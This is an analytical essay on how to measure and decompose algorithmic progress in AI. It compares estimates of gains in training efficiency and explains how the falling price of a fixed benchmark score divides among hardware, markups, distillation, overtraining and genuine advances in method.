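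If algorithms improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to list the improvements and measure them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models, removing one modern component at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most components saved less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate measurements, including the change of architecture described below, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the pre-2017 baseline. Estimates from other research added about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a 76-fold gain, which leaves a factor of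 about 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that the gain from some improvements grows with the size of the training run. The most important of these is the switch from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, to the transformer, which relates all the tokens in a passage to each other directly. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at the easiest loss level they tested, and 29 times less at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a 77-fold reduction.

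The second such improvement is the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. It replaced a 2020 rule that put too much of the budget into model size, an error that made little difference in small runs but more in large ones.

At the compute budgets of 2023, the extrapolated gains are:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Correct balance of size and data | 3.7 |
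| Everything that doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| **Total** | **about 3,360** |

The first two make up 88% of the total on a log scale. The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budget is about a million times the compute at which the fitted trend begins. In an abstract for the ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for 6,930-fold instead of 3,360-fold, which gives an idea of how uncertain the total is. The part that doesn't depend on scale was 2.6-fold in both versions, so the whole difference came from the extrapolated part.

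Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap to Ho and colleagues at 6.5-fold, but the 22,000-fold figure for Ho and colleagues starts in 2014, while their own total starts in 2012. Over the same eleven years, the 2.83-fold yearly rate they attribute to Ho and colleagues would compound to about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be 28-fold. However, the total from Gundlach and colleagues implies that compute needs halve about every 11 months, which is well inside the 4.5- to 14.3-month interval, so the two estimates of the historical trend's size are compatible. The two groups disagree about what the trend consists of, and so about who benefits from it and whether it can continue without more compute.

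### Why a gain that grows with scale has no clean split

In an invented example of the problem, a new method trained with 10²⁰ FLOP performs as well as the old method with ten times the compute. With 10²³ FLOP, it performs as well as the old method with a hundred times the compute. The table gives the compute that the old method would need in each case.

| | Run of 10²⁰ FLOP | Run of 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
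| Old method | 10²⁰ | 10²³ |
| New method | 10²¹ | 10²⁵ |

When a developer moves from the old method at 10²⁰ FLOP to the new method at 10²³ FLOP, effective compute grows 100,000-fold, or five factors of ten. If the developer increases compute first, compute contributes three factors of ten and the method two. If the developer changes the method first, the method contributes one and compute four. The split depends on the order because one factor of ten requires both changes and is credited to whichever comes second. The method's share is therefore 40% or 20%, and the Shapley value, which averages the two, is 30%.

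If the new method were equivalent to ten times the compute at every scale, this problem would disappear. Effective compute would grow 10,000-fold, with a tenfold gain from the method and a 1,000-fold gain from the chips, regardless of which came first. The formula at the start of this section assumes that the gain from a method is the same at every scale.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on which method is used as the reference. Suppose the developer adopts the new method at once and then increases compute fourfold a year for five years, or about a thousandfold in total. Algorithmic efficiency rises from 10 to 100 relative to the old method, or 58% a year, even though nobody invents anything during those years. It doesn't rise at all if the new method is the reference. For real architectures, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that transformers with a mixture-of-experts design gain 63%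 a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but 0% a year when compared with ordinary transformers.

The price of a fixed capability depends on the efficiency gain at the old scale. In the example, a seller matching the old model, which was trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, can use the new method to cut training compute by somewhat less than tenfold. Only a developer training a far more capable model gets the hundredfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a very small training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress could yield only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over the same period.

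The data are too noisy to show whether the method of Ho and colleagues mistakes a scale effect for progress over time, particularly because later models also tended to be larger. A commenter on an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that it does. The commenter argued that the data from after 2018 include models of many sizes, so if later models trained with the same compute were no better, the fit should have shown no progress. But the preferred formula uses the same exponents for all architectures and dates, so it cannot represent a transformer advantage that grows with scale. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with varying exponents, and these predicted the data almost as well.

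### Byrnes's critique and the replies

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) builds on these experiments. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training data, improvements to the core learning method have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He says that he wrote the piece quickly and has never trained a language model.

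He separates these improvements from two others that often get the same label, better data and software tuning for particular chips. Better data helps a great deal on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The gains from tuning are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

Byrnes checks these guesses against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73 seven years later. This 600-fold fall means that the cost halved every nine months, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found. Byrnes suggests that the fall could come from multiplying a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning and 8-fold from better data. Only the hardware factor rests on a measured trend, so the breakdown shows little more than that his account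 is possible.

Byrnes also suspects double counting in a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, and because the larger number is harder to coordinate, the figure drops to 40%. The company then writes software that restores the 60%. An engineer might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an analyst who uses the growth in chips to measure the growth in computing has already assumed that the chips are as well used as before, so multiplying by the 1.5-fold gain counts it twice.

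Commenters raised several objections:

- Amodei was estimating the current rate, so compounding it over seven years, as Byrnes did, attributes more to him than he claimed. Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements to find.
- The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues covered only a handful of the improvements in use. One commenter listed more than a dozen others from recent Chinese models and estimated that a single new optimiser was worth about twofold. An author of the paper replied that it covers only the period up to the first half of 2023 and that later innovations matter.
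- The experiments may have been too small to show the benefits of methods designed for large models. Byrnes accepts that the accounting probably contains inaccuracies. According to him, Anson Ho raised the same point in a blog post but endorsed the main argument about scale.
- Reinforcement learning and other training after the pretraining stage also count as efficiency, because a small model that has had it can match a larger one that hasn't. Perplexity barely registers this.

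The last objection is the most serious for anyone using these numbers today. Buyers pay for solved tasks, and much recent progress has come from stages of training that perplexity-based estimates leave out. So neither the 2.7-fold rate nor Byrnes's 30% describes the quantity that matters most for prices, and the objection doesn't vindicate the older estimates.

The same discussion shows how hard it is to separate the effects of methods from those of data. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched the score of two 2023 model families on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of the compute. The commenter who brought it up saw an unexplained algorithmic advantage. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books, and that the older model's advantage is odd evidence for progress over time.

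### Newer estimates on benchmarks

Estimates based on benchmarks can include the later stages of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed:

**Capability = k × log(training compute) + quality of methods**

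The value of k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share methods and data and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them avoids the problem that newer models also tend to be larger. The average k was 0.168, which means ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, the quality term rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing that by k gives 1.77, and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year.

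The uncertainty in k makes this figure very imprecise. The first two Llama generations give gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Compute seems to have helped less within that family, so the formula attributes more of the general improvement to methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. With the uncertainty within each family included, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test whether the gain is the same at every scale, so they assume it is, although the LSTM experiments contradict this.

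The sixfold rate may also include some gains from using more compute to answer each question. Every model that set a new record on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The formula counts only training compute, so any increase in score from longer answers is counted as an improvement in training methods.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much of the progress was common to all developers. It uses MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning. The paper's regression splits the log-odds of each score into contributions from training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the individual model.

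Between the first and last periods, progress shared across developers was equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute. The periods' midpoints are about 20 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year. Differences between developers were larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. After adjusting for release period, models near the top of a single developer's efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

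Some of this advantage may come from uncounted compute used for distillation or synthetic data, since Mertens and colleagues count only each model's own training run. They list teacher models among the factors that could make a developer look efficient.

Growth in compute explains most of the improvement in the best models' scores. Training compute for the best-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold between the first and last periods. In the regression, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so the growth in compute added about 2.9, while shared progress added about 0.7. Models that only have to reach an old score, however, need far less compute than before. The compute needed for a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers in a little over two years, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included, or very roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

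Researchers use the term catch-up progress for how quickly it gets cheaper to train a model that matches an existing model's capability. MIRI's Technical Governance Team puts it at 16- to 60-fold a year. It should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can skip much of the leaders' exploration. It is also closer to what drives the price of a fixed capability, since buyers of a cheap model don't care whether its developer invented the methods used to train it. But like a fixed-score price series, a catch-up rate follows the single best model at each date, so one distilled or contaminated model can inflate it.

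Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure progress by the length of tasks that agents can complete instead of a benchmark score. In their model, spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons have both grown at constant rates since 2019, they derive that the growth rate of horizons must be proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, horizons would too. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, agents would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. This result assumes that algorithms can't keep improving at the old pace without more compute, and Whitfill and colleagues have only limited experimental evidence for that.

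| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.4) | Pretraining compute for a given perplexity, 2012 to 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Known improvements over LSTMs, at growing scale, 2012 to 2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5-fold | Progress shared by all developers on MMLU-Pro |
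| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Training compute for a given level on a combined capability scale |
| MIRI's Technical Governance Team | 16- to 60-fold | Training compute to catch up with an existing capability |

Averaging these rates would be a mistake. The 2.1-fold rate describes a developer whose budget grows every year, and most of that improvement would disappear if the budget stayed constant. The catch-up rates include the effects of other developers' spending.

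### How much depends on the rate

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how the uncertainty affects a forecast of whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate indefinitely with no additional chips or human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, this requires that AI take over research tasks quickly enough, and that the amount of AI research from a given stock of compute grow quickly enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

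He tests the second condition by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, both in log points a year. The ratio has to exceed 1. Staff grew by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency, he pools four estimates and gives half the weight to one inferred from inference prices, because running AI researchers is inference. The ratio is easy to recompute for each estimate alone:

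| Source for the growth of efficiency | Log points per year | Ratio to staff growth |
|---|---|---|
| Inference prices | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Scale-independent gains only (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Tadepalli's weighted average** | **0.92** | **1.07** |
| Equal weights | 0.79 | 0.92 |

His baseline passes the test by 7%, and giving the four sources equal weight would make it fail.

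Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He cautions that 49% isn't the probability of such an acceleration, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest comes from interactions between the rate of efficiency progress and the other inputs. The acceleration never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fastest fifth.

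The scale-independent rate, the lowest row among his sources, deserves more attention than its one-sixth weight suggests. His scenario holds physical compute fixed, so a method whose advantage grows only with larger training runs can't keep delivering gains. That may make this rate the most relevant of the three training estimates for this question. But it comes from small experiments on methods from before mid-2023, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developers have found since.

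## Dividing a fall in price among hardware, markups, algorithms and allocation

Training efficiency is only one of the things that determine the price of AI, so explaining why that price is falling requires starting with the price itself and separating the causes. Gundlach and colleagues do this in the March 2026 version of *The Price of Progress*. They take the yearly fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score, divide out one factor for shrinking markups and another for better chips, and call the rest algorithmic progress. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to tell whether each factor measures what it is supposed to.

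### The data and the regression

Artificial Analysis lists what each provider charges per token, but its past prices are hard to get. Gundlach and colleagues recovered them from Internet Archive copies of its pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and kept the lowest input and output price for each model. They took each model's scores and its input and output token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark records, then multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of a benchmark run. Each change in a model's price counts as a new observation, so GPQA Diamond has 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models.

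Providers charge less for "cached" tokens, which are text they have already processed. On GPQA Diamond, these tokens are so few and so cheap that Gundlach and colleagues ignore them. On SWE-bench Verified, they account for much of the cost, and the researchers use recent prices because no record of past ones exists. The SWE-bench estimates would be unreliable even with a larger sample.

The regression is:

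**Log price of a run = constant + score effect × log-odds of score + trend × time + error**

The trend is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. A trend of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of 5.3 each year. The main sample contains only models that were on the cost-performance frontier when they appeared.

### Three steps from 5.3 to 3.2

On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.32-fold per year for all models on the frontier and 4.60-fold for open-weight models alone. Competition should keep open-weight prices close to cost, so Gundlach and colleagues attribute the ratio of the two rates, 1.15, to falling markups on models that only one company sells. They then divide the open-weight rate by 1.43 to account for better hardware, which leaves a 3.22-fold fall per year.

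| Factor | Yearly fall | In logs | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markups (5.32 ÷ 4.60) | 1.15-fold | 0.14 | 9% |
| Hardware | 1.43-fold | 0.36 | 21% |
| Residual | 3.22-fold | 1.17 | 70% |
| **Total** | **5.32-fold** | **1.67** | **100%** |

The shares use logs because the factors multiply. Each factor adds the same amount to the total log change whatever order the factors are counted in, so this split doesn't need the Shapley values that researchers use to divide up a change measured in points of perplexity.

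In the identity for cost per solved task, the hardware step removes only the purchase price and peak speed of chips, and the markup step removes only the difference between two groups of sellers. Everything else stays in the residual, including tokens per task, FLOP per token, utilisation and any change in margins on open-weight models.

The 90% interval for the residual runs from 1.5 to 6.8, which is probably too narrow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it by dividing both ends of the open-weight interval by 1.43, as if the hardware rate were known exactly, and the regression treats several prices of one model as independent observations.

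### The hardware factor

The factor of 1.43 appears to come from an error. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate whose title says that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Their appendix describes this as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which would give 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. But a 30% rise in performance per dollar lowers cost by only 23%, so the correct divisor is 1.30.

The error happens to move the number toward Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49. The table shows the residual under both rates and under the faster growth between early 2024 and late 2025.

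| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Residual | Residual's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 (older Epoch AI rate) | 3.54 | 76% |
| 1.43 (used in the paper) | 3.22 | 70% |
| 1.49 (new purchases, 2023 to 2025) | 3.09 | 68% |
| 1.67 (new purchases, early 2024 to late 2025) | 2.76 | 61% |

The residual stays near 3 throughout, so the slip matters little. It does cause some confusion later, when Tadepalli reports a hardware component of about 1.3 next to the residual of 3.22, because the two multiply to 4.2 instead of 4.6.

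If chips were so scarce that their owners kept the gain from better hardware as rent, customers didn't get that saving. Dividing the fall in price by the rate of hardware improvement would then remove a saving that was never in the price, and make the residual too low.

Hardware's share of the fall in price also varies with the score. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped all models by GPQA Diamond score and followed the cheapest in each group, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A hardware factor of 1.43 accounts for about 10% of the fall in the highest group and two thirds of the fall in the lowest. The figure of 5.3 averages over markets in which the causes contribute very different shares.

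In an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided having to separate out the effect of hardware by comparing old and new models at mid-2025 prices instead of release prices. On any given day, providers run every model on current chips, so hardware improvement roughly cancels out. The method works only if providers keep serving old models efficiently and keep their prices up to date. The March 2026 paper gives some reason to doubt this, because cheap platforms sometimes drop older models, and companies that sell their own models rarely change a price after launch.

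### Is the ratio really a markup?

The markup step depends on open-weight prices staying close to cost. In the earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues use the cheapest provider's price because the developer of an open-weight model often charges much more than independent hosts do, and because fast service costs more to supply. When a commenter questioned whether the lowest price equals the cost of serving one more request, the reply accepted that many providers probably still set prices with speed in mind.

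The table repeats the calculation on AIME and without the restriction to frontier models.

| Benchmark and sample | All models | Open-weight models | Ratio | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier | 5.32 (2.45 to 11.53) | 4.60 (2.20 to 9.65) | 1.15 | 3.22 (1.54 to 6.75) |
| AIME, frontier | 11.66 (5.25 to 25.91) | 4.68 (1.94 to 11.27) | 2.49 | 3.28 (1.36 to 7.89) |
| GPQA Diamond, no restriction | 3.77 (2.09 to 6.81) | 1.21 (0.61 to 2.43) | 3.10 | 0.85 (0.43 to 1.70) |
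| AIME, no restriction | 6.99 (3.69 to 13.24) | 2.66 (1.37 to 5.16) | 2.63 | 1.86 (0.96 to 3.61) |

*Yearly price falls, with 90% intervals in brackets. The residual is the open-weight figure divided by 1.43.*

SWE-bench Verified is missing because almost none of the models tested on it are open-weight. Its overall rate of price decline is 4.7-fold a year, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32. A value below 1 would mean prices rose, so the data don't establish that they fell.

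On the AIME frontier, the same method attributes 37% of the fall in price to markups, compared with 9% on GPQA Diamond. Over the 19 months of data, the AIME ratio implies that markups shrank more than fourfold, while the GPQA ratio implies that they shrank by about a fifth. This difference is hard to believe if the ratio measures markups, because a provider charges the same for a token whether the customer is doing mathematics or chemistry. The two frontiers don't contain exactly the same models, but they would have to differ a great deal to produce that gap.

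The AIME ratio more likely includes some technical progress. Companies with closed models may have learned to solve competition problems in fewer tokens before developers of open-weight models did. That would make closed models cheaper per problem without any change in margins.

Chance could also explain it. Gundlach and colleagues give no intervals for the ratios. If the two estimates behind each ratio were independent, the 90% intervals would be roughly 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 to 8.2 on AIME. The true intervals are probably narrower because the samples overlap, but no published result rules out a ratio of 1 on either benchmark.

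The ratio also doesn't quite match the paper's description of it as the closed-weight rate divided by the open-weight rate, because the tables contain no estimate for closed models alone. The 5.32 comes from a sample that includes open-weight models, which should pull the ratio toward 1. The difference might be larger for closed models alone.

The step does not account for a fall in open-weight margins. Suppose the cheapest hosts charged twice their costs at the start of a year and 1.5 times their costs at the end. That alone would make open-weight prices fall 1.33-fold, and the calculation would count the fall as algorithmic progress. Correcting for it would reduce the residual from 3.22 to 2.4.

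### Off the frontier, the gain disappears

The third row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the conclusion that algorithms improve threefold a year. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.21-fold a year, which is less than the hardware factor. Dividing by that factor leaves a residual of 0.85. Taken literally, this means models needed about 18% more computation each year for the same score. The interval extends to 1.70, which allows some improvement, but nothing close to threefold. Using a hardware factor of 1.30 raises the residual only to 0.93.

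Gundlach and colleagues think many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap GPQA score, such as fast answers or skill at other tasks, and that restricting the sample to the frontier filters out their models. That is reasonable, and a buyer who wants the cheapest way to get a given score will ignore those models anyway. In the earlier analysis, however, they said they didn't quite know why the trend was so much slower across all models in a competitive market.

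The filter may produce part of the measured fall in price. Suppose that nobody makes any progress, and that each month a developer releases a model with the same score at a price drawn at random from $1, $2 and $4. The filter discards every release that costs more than an earlier one. If the first model costs $4, the remaining prices can only stay level or fall, and they end up at $1. A regression on them would find a steep decline that came entirely from chance. In the real data, this effect adds to any real progress, and its size is unknown.

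The earlier analysis found a similar gap on MMLU-Pro. Prices fell 7- to 28-fold a year, or about 12-fold on average, when it tracked only the cheapest open-weight model in each of three score bands. A regression that included ordinary models gave a fall of 3- to 4-fold a year. Both estimates use the price per token rather than per benchmark run, so they leave out changes in the length of answers.

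This choice matters far more than the hardware factor in Tadepalli's forecast, which requires a certain ratio to exceed 1. The baseline ratio is 1.07, and the figure of 3.22 has half the weight in it. Using 1.30 or 1.49 for hardware gives a ratio of 1.12 or 1.04, which is still above 1. Using the unrestricted residual of 0.85 lowers the ratio to about 0.3.

### What is left in the residual

Even if 3.2 is the right number, calling it "algorithmic" is generous. Gundlach and colleagues use the word broadly, giving better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as examples. The figure also includes overtraining, better serving software and the higher utilisation that a host gets from having more customers. The price regression cannot distinguish any of these from a scientific discovery.

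Some of these effects can be separated for open-weight models. The earlier analysis splits the token price into the number of active parameters and the cost per active parameter. Distillation, overtraining and sparse designs reduce the first. Better caching and scheduling reduce the second, as does speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check. The trend in cost per active parameter was relatively small among the high-scoring models, so Gundlach and colleagues expected that conventional techniques could still lower it. The split doesn't show why a smaller model became good enough, so it can't separate overtraining from real advances in method.

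Tadepalli acknowledges that raw price falls partly reflect developers' use of training compute to make inference cheaper. He contrasts them with the hardware-adjusted figure of 3.22, which he finds close to the 2.7-fold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency, and concludes that the two kinds of measurement agree. However, neither division in *The Price of Progress* removes the effect of that training compute, so the 3.22 still includes it.

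The agreement also looks weaker when both figures are in the same units. If a developer uses a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency to shrink the model and its data equally, the model becomes only 1.6 times smaller. Other sources would then have to account for the remaining factor of 2 in a 3.2-fold fall in the cost of inference.

### The case for distillation

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that most of that fall comes from distillation. Developers use the largest models to train small ones, so the small models improve as the largest ones do. Each year, small models pass scores that used to require a much bigger model. On this view, the threefold rate has little to do with new learning algorithms.

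A commenter objected that distillation should help only once. Small models get much better for their size when developers first adopt it, but after that, the commenter argued, small and large models improve together. Google's Gemini 3 Flash presumably trails Gemini 3 Pro by about as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro, so distillation adds no further gain unless the technique itself improves.

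Byrnes replied with an example. Suppose one developer distils an older Claude model into a 100-billion-parameter model, and another distils the newer Claude Opus 4.5 into a 40-billion-parameter model. The better teacher may make up for the smaller student's size, so both students get the same scores while the second needs 2.5 times less computation per token. The commenter accepted that this could happen at a fixed score, but suggested that training on a teacher's written-out reasoning might count as an algorithmic gain.

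Both can be right because they hold different things constant. The commenter compares a small model with the large model of the same year, and that gap need not change. The price of a fixed score depends on how small a model can be and still reach the score, and that size can keep falling as long as teachers improve. The improvement then comes from the teacher, whose developer used more training compute, better methods or both. Distillation passes the improvement on to the cheap model but doesn't explain what made the teacher better.

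Byrnes does not measure distillation's share, and the price data suggest at least one rival explanation, the use of mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, these made up much of the frontier at medium and high cost, while dense models were better value only at low scores. They warn that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages, such as better data. Mixture-of-experts models can also be distilled, so the two explanations overlap. Refitting the price regression without the distilled models would show how much of the 3.2 remains, but developers would have to disclose which models were distilled.

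### Taking the allocation effect out

When developers publish how much compute they used for training, an analyst can estimate how much of the residual is due to training compute. Suppose the price of a fixed score falls sevenfold in a year among open-weight models, better chips account for a factor of 1.4, and markups and tokens per task don't change. The residual is then a factor of 5. The old model has 70 billion parameters and took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The new one has 14 billion, a fifth as many, and took 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

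According to the refitted Chinchilla law, the old methods could have reached the same loss with a model as small as 35 billion parameters if they had used the new training budget. So the extra training accounts for the halving from 70 billion to 35 billion, and better methods account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

Now suppose the new model had a teacher, and that training and running the teacher brings the total to 30.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The old methods could have trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters using that much compute, which changes the result a lot.

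| | Without the teacher | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for the new model | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 30.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Size that the old methods could reach | 35 billion parameters | 17.5 billion parameters |
| Hardware factor | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Allocation factor | 2 | 4 |
| Algorithmic factor | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| **Total fall in price** | **7-fold** | **7-fold** |

Assigning the whole teacher to one student is an extreme assumption, so the two columns are best read as the ends of a range. The calculation also assumes that equal loss means equal benchmark scores, and the 17.5-billion figure depends on an uncertain extrapolation of the scaling law. If the new methods work better at larger scale, the split also depends on whether the calculation starts from the old methods or the new ones.

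Developers of closed models rarely publish training compute, but rough bounds are still possible. Tadepalli summarises the exchange rate found by Villalobos and Atkinson as a tenfold saving in inference for 10 to 100 times more training compute. Applied to the GPQA residual of 3.22, it gives:

| Yearly growth in training compute at a fixed score | Algorithmic factor at the best exchange rate | At the worst exchange rate |
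|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If developers trained each year's cheapest model on three times as much compute as the previous year's, the algorithmic gain could be from 10% to 90% a year. A tenfold annual increase would explain the whole residual even at the worst rate. A value below 1 means that, at that rate, the extra training should have cut prices by more than the data show.

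A longer period narrows the range, because under the refitted law overtraining can shrink a well-balanced model only about 6.5-fold. The residual of 3.22 a year compounds to about 6.4-fold over the 19 months of data, just under that limit. Overtraining couldn't explain all of it in practice, because approaching the limit takes an almost unlimited amount of data, and some developers were already overtraining heavily in early 2024. If the residual kept growing at the same rate for three years, it would reach 33-fold, and most of it would have to come from something other than overtraining. Distillation avoids the overtraining limit as long as teacher models keep improving.

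### A check based on energy

Measuring efficiency by energy use instead of price excludes sellers' markups. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) used about a million chat and reasoning questions to test models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. They divided the share of good answers by the chip's average power draw. For each year, they paired the best such model with one of the best chips available at the time.

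| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues divide into 3.1-fold from models and 1.7-fold from hardware. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own estimate of algorithmic progress. But their estimate is a rate per year, and a 3.1-fold gain over two years is about 1.8-fold a year.

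The two numbers also measure different things. The success rate rose 3.1-fold, from 23.2% to 71.3%, so the model factor seems to be only the improvement in accuracy. A fixed-capability price would measure how much less power a 2025 model needs to match the 2023 success rate of 23.2%. A much smaller model could probably do that, and the reduction might be far more than threefold.

Accuracy per watt is an odd measure here because it ignores time. A chip that draws half the power but takes four times as long scores twice as well, although each answer uses twice as much energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which counts the energy of a whole answer. It rose 18-fold, with models again contributing a factor of 3.1 and hardware a factor of 5.9. On a log scale, hardware accounts for about a third of the gain per watt and about 60% of the gain per joule. Part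 of the 5.9 may be due to the models, because a model with fewer active parameters or shorter answers also finishes sooner.

So the energy study doesn't confirm the threefold rate. Its side experiments are more useful here because they show how large the serving effects in a price residual can be. The main comparisons ran one request at a time, but running 64 together on an Nvidia B200 gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule. Storing the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5, with a small loss of accuracy. Either change alone could produce a year's worth of residual without a new model.

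The study also suggests a better design, which is to run an old and a new model on both an old and a new chip. These four measurements would show directly how much each change saves, and whether the new model benefits more than the old one from the new chip. Saad-Falcon and colleagues already measure many models on several chips. To get a fixed-capability figure from such data, an analyst would have to compare models with equal scores and count the energy used for each answer.

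### What an evaluator should publish

Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish prices and resource use along with scores. To divide a price fall properly, a researcher would need the following for every benchmark result:

- **Tokens:** the input, output, reasoning and cached tokens for each question, with the number of repeated runs and the result of each. Totals alone hide the cost of failed attempts.
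- **Prices:** the date, the exact model version and reasoning setting, and every provider's price for each kind of token, including cached ones. The lowest price alone doesn't show how margins vary.
- **Serving conditions:** the type and number of chips, the number format, the batch size and the speed of the answers. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can record these, along with chip-hours and energy. For closed models, only the provider can supply them.
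- **Training:** total and active parameters, training tokens, and the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the model learned from a teacher, the record should name the teacher and give its compute as well. Evaluators can't measure any of this, but they can ask developers and note which ones refuse.
- **A fixed reference:** a few old models that the evaluator runs again on new chips and new serving software. If the model and its number format stay the same, any fall in its cost must come from the hardware, the software or the way the provider runs it.
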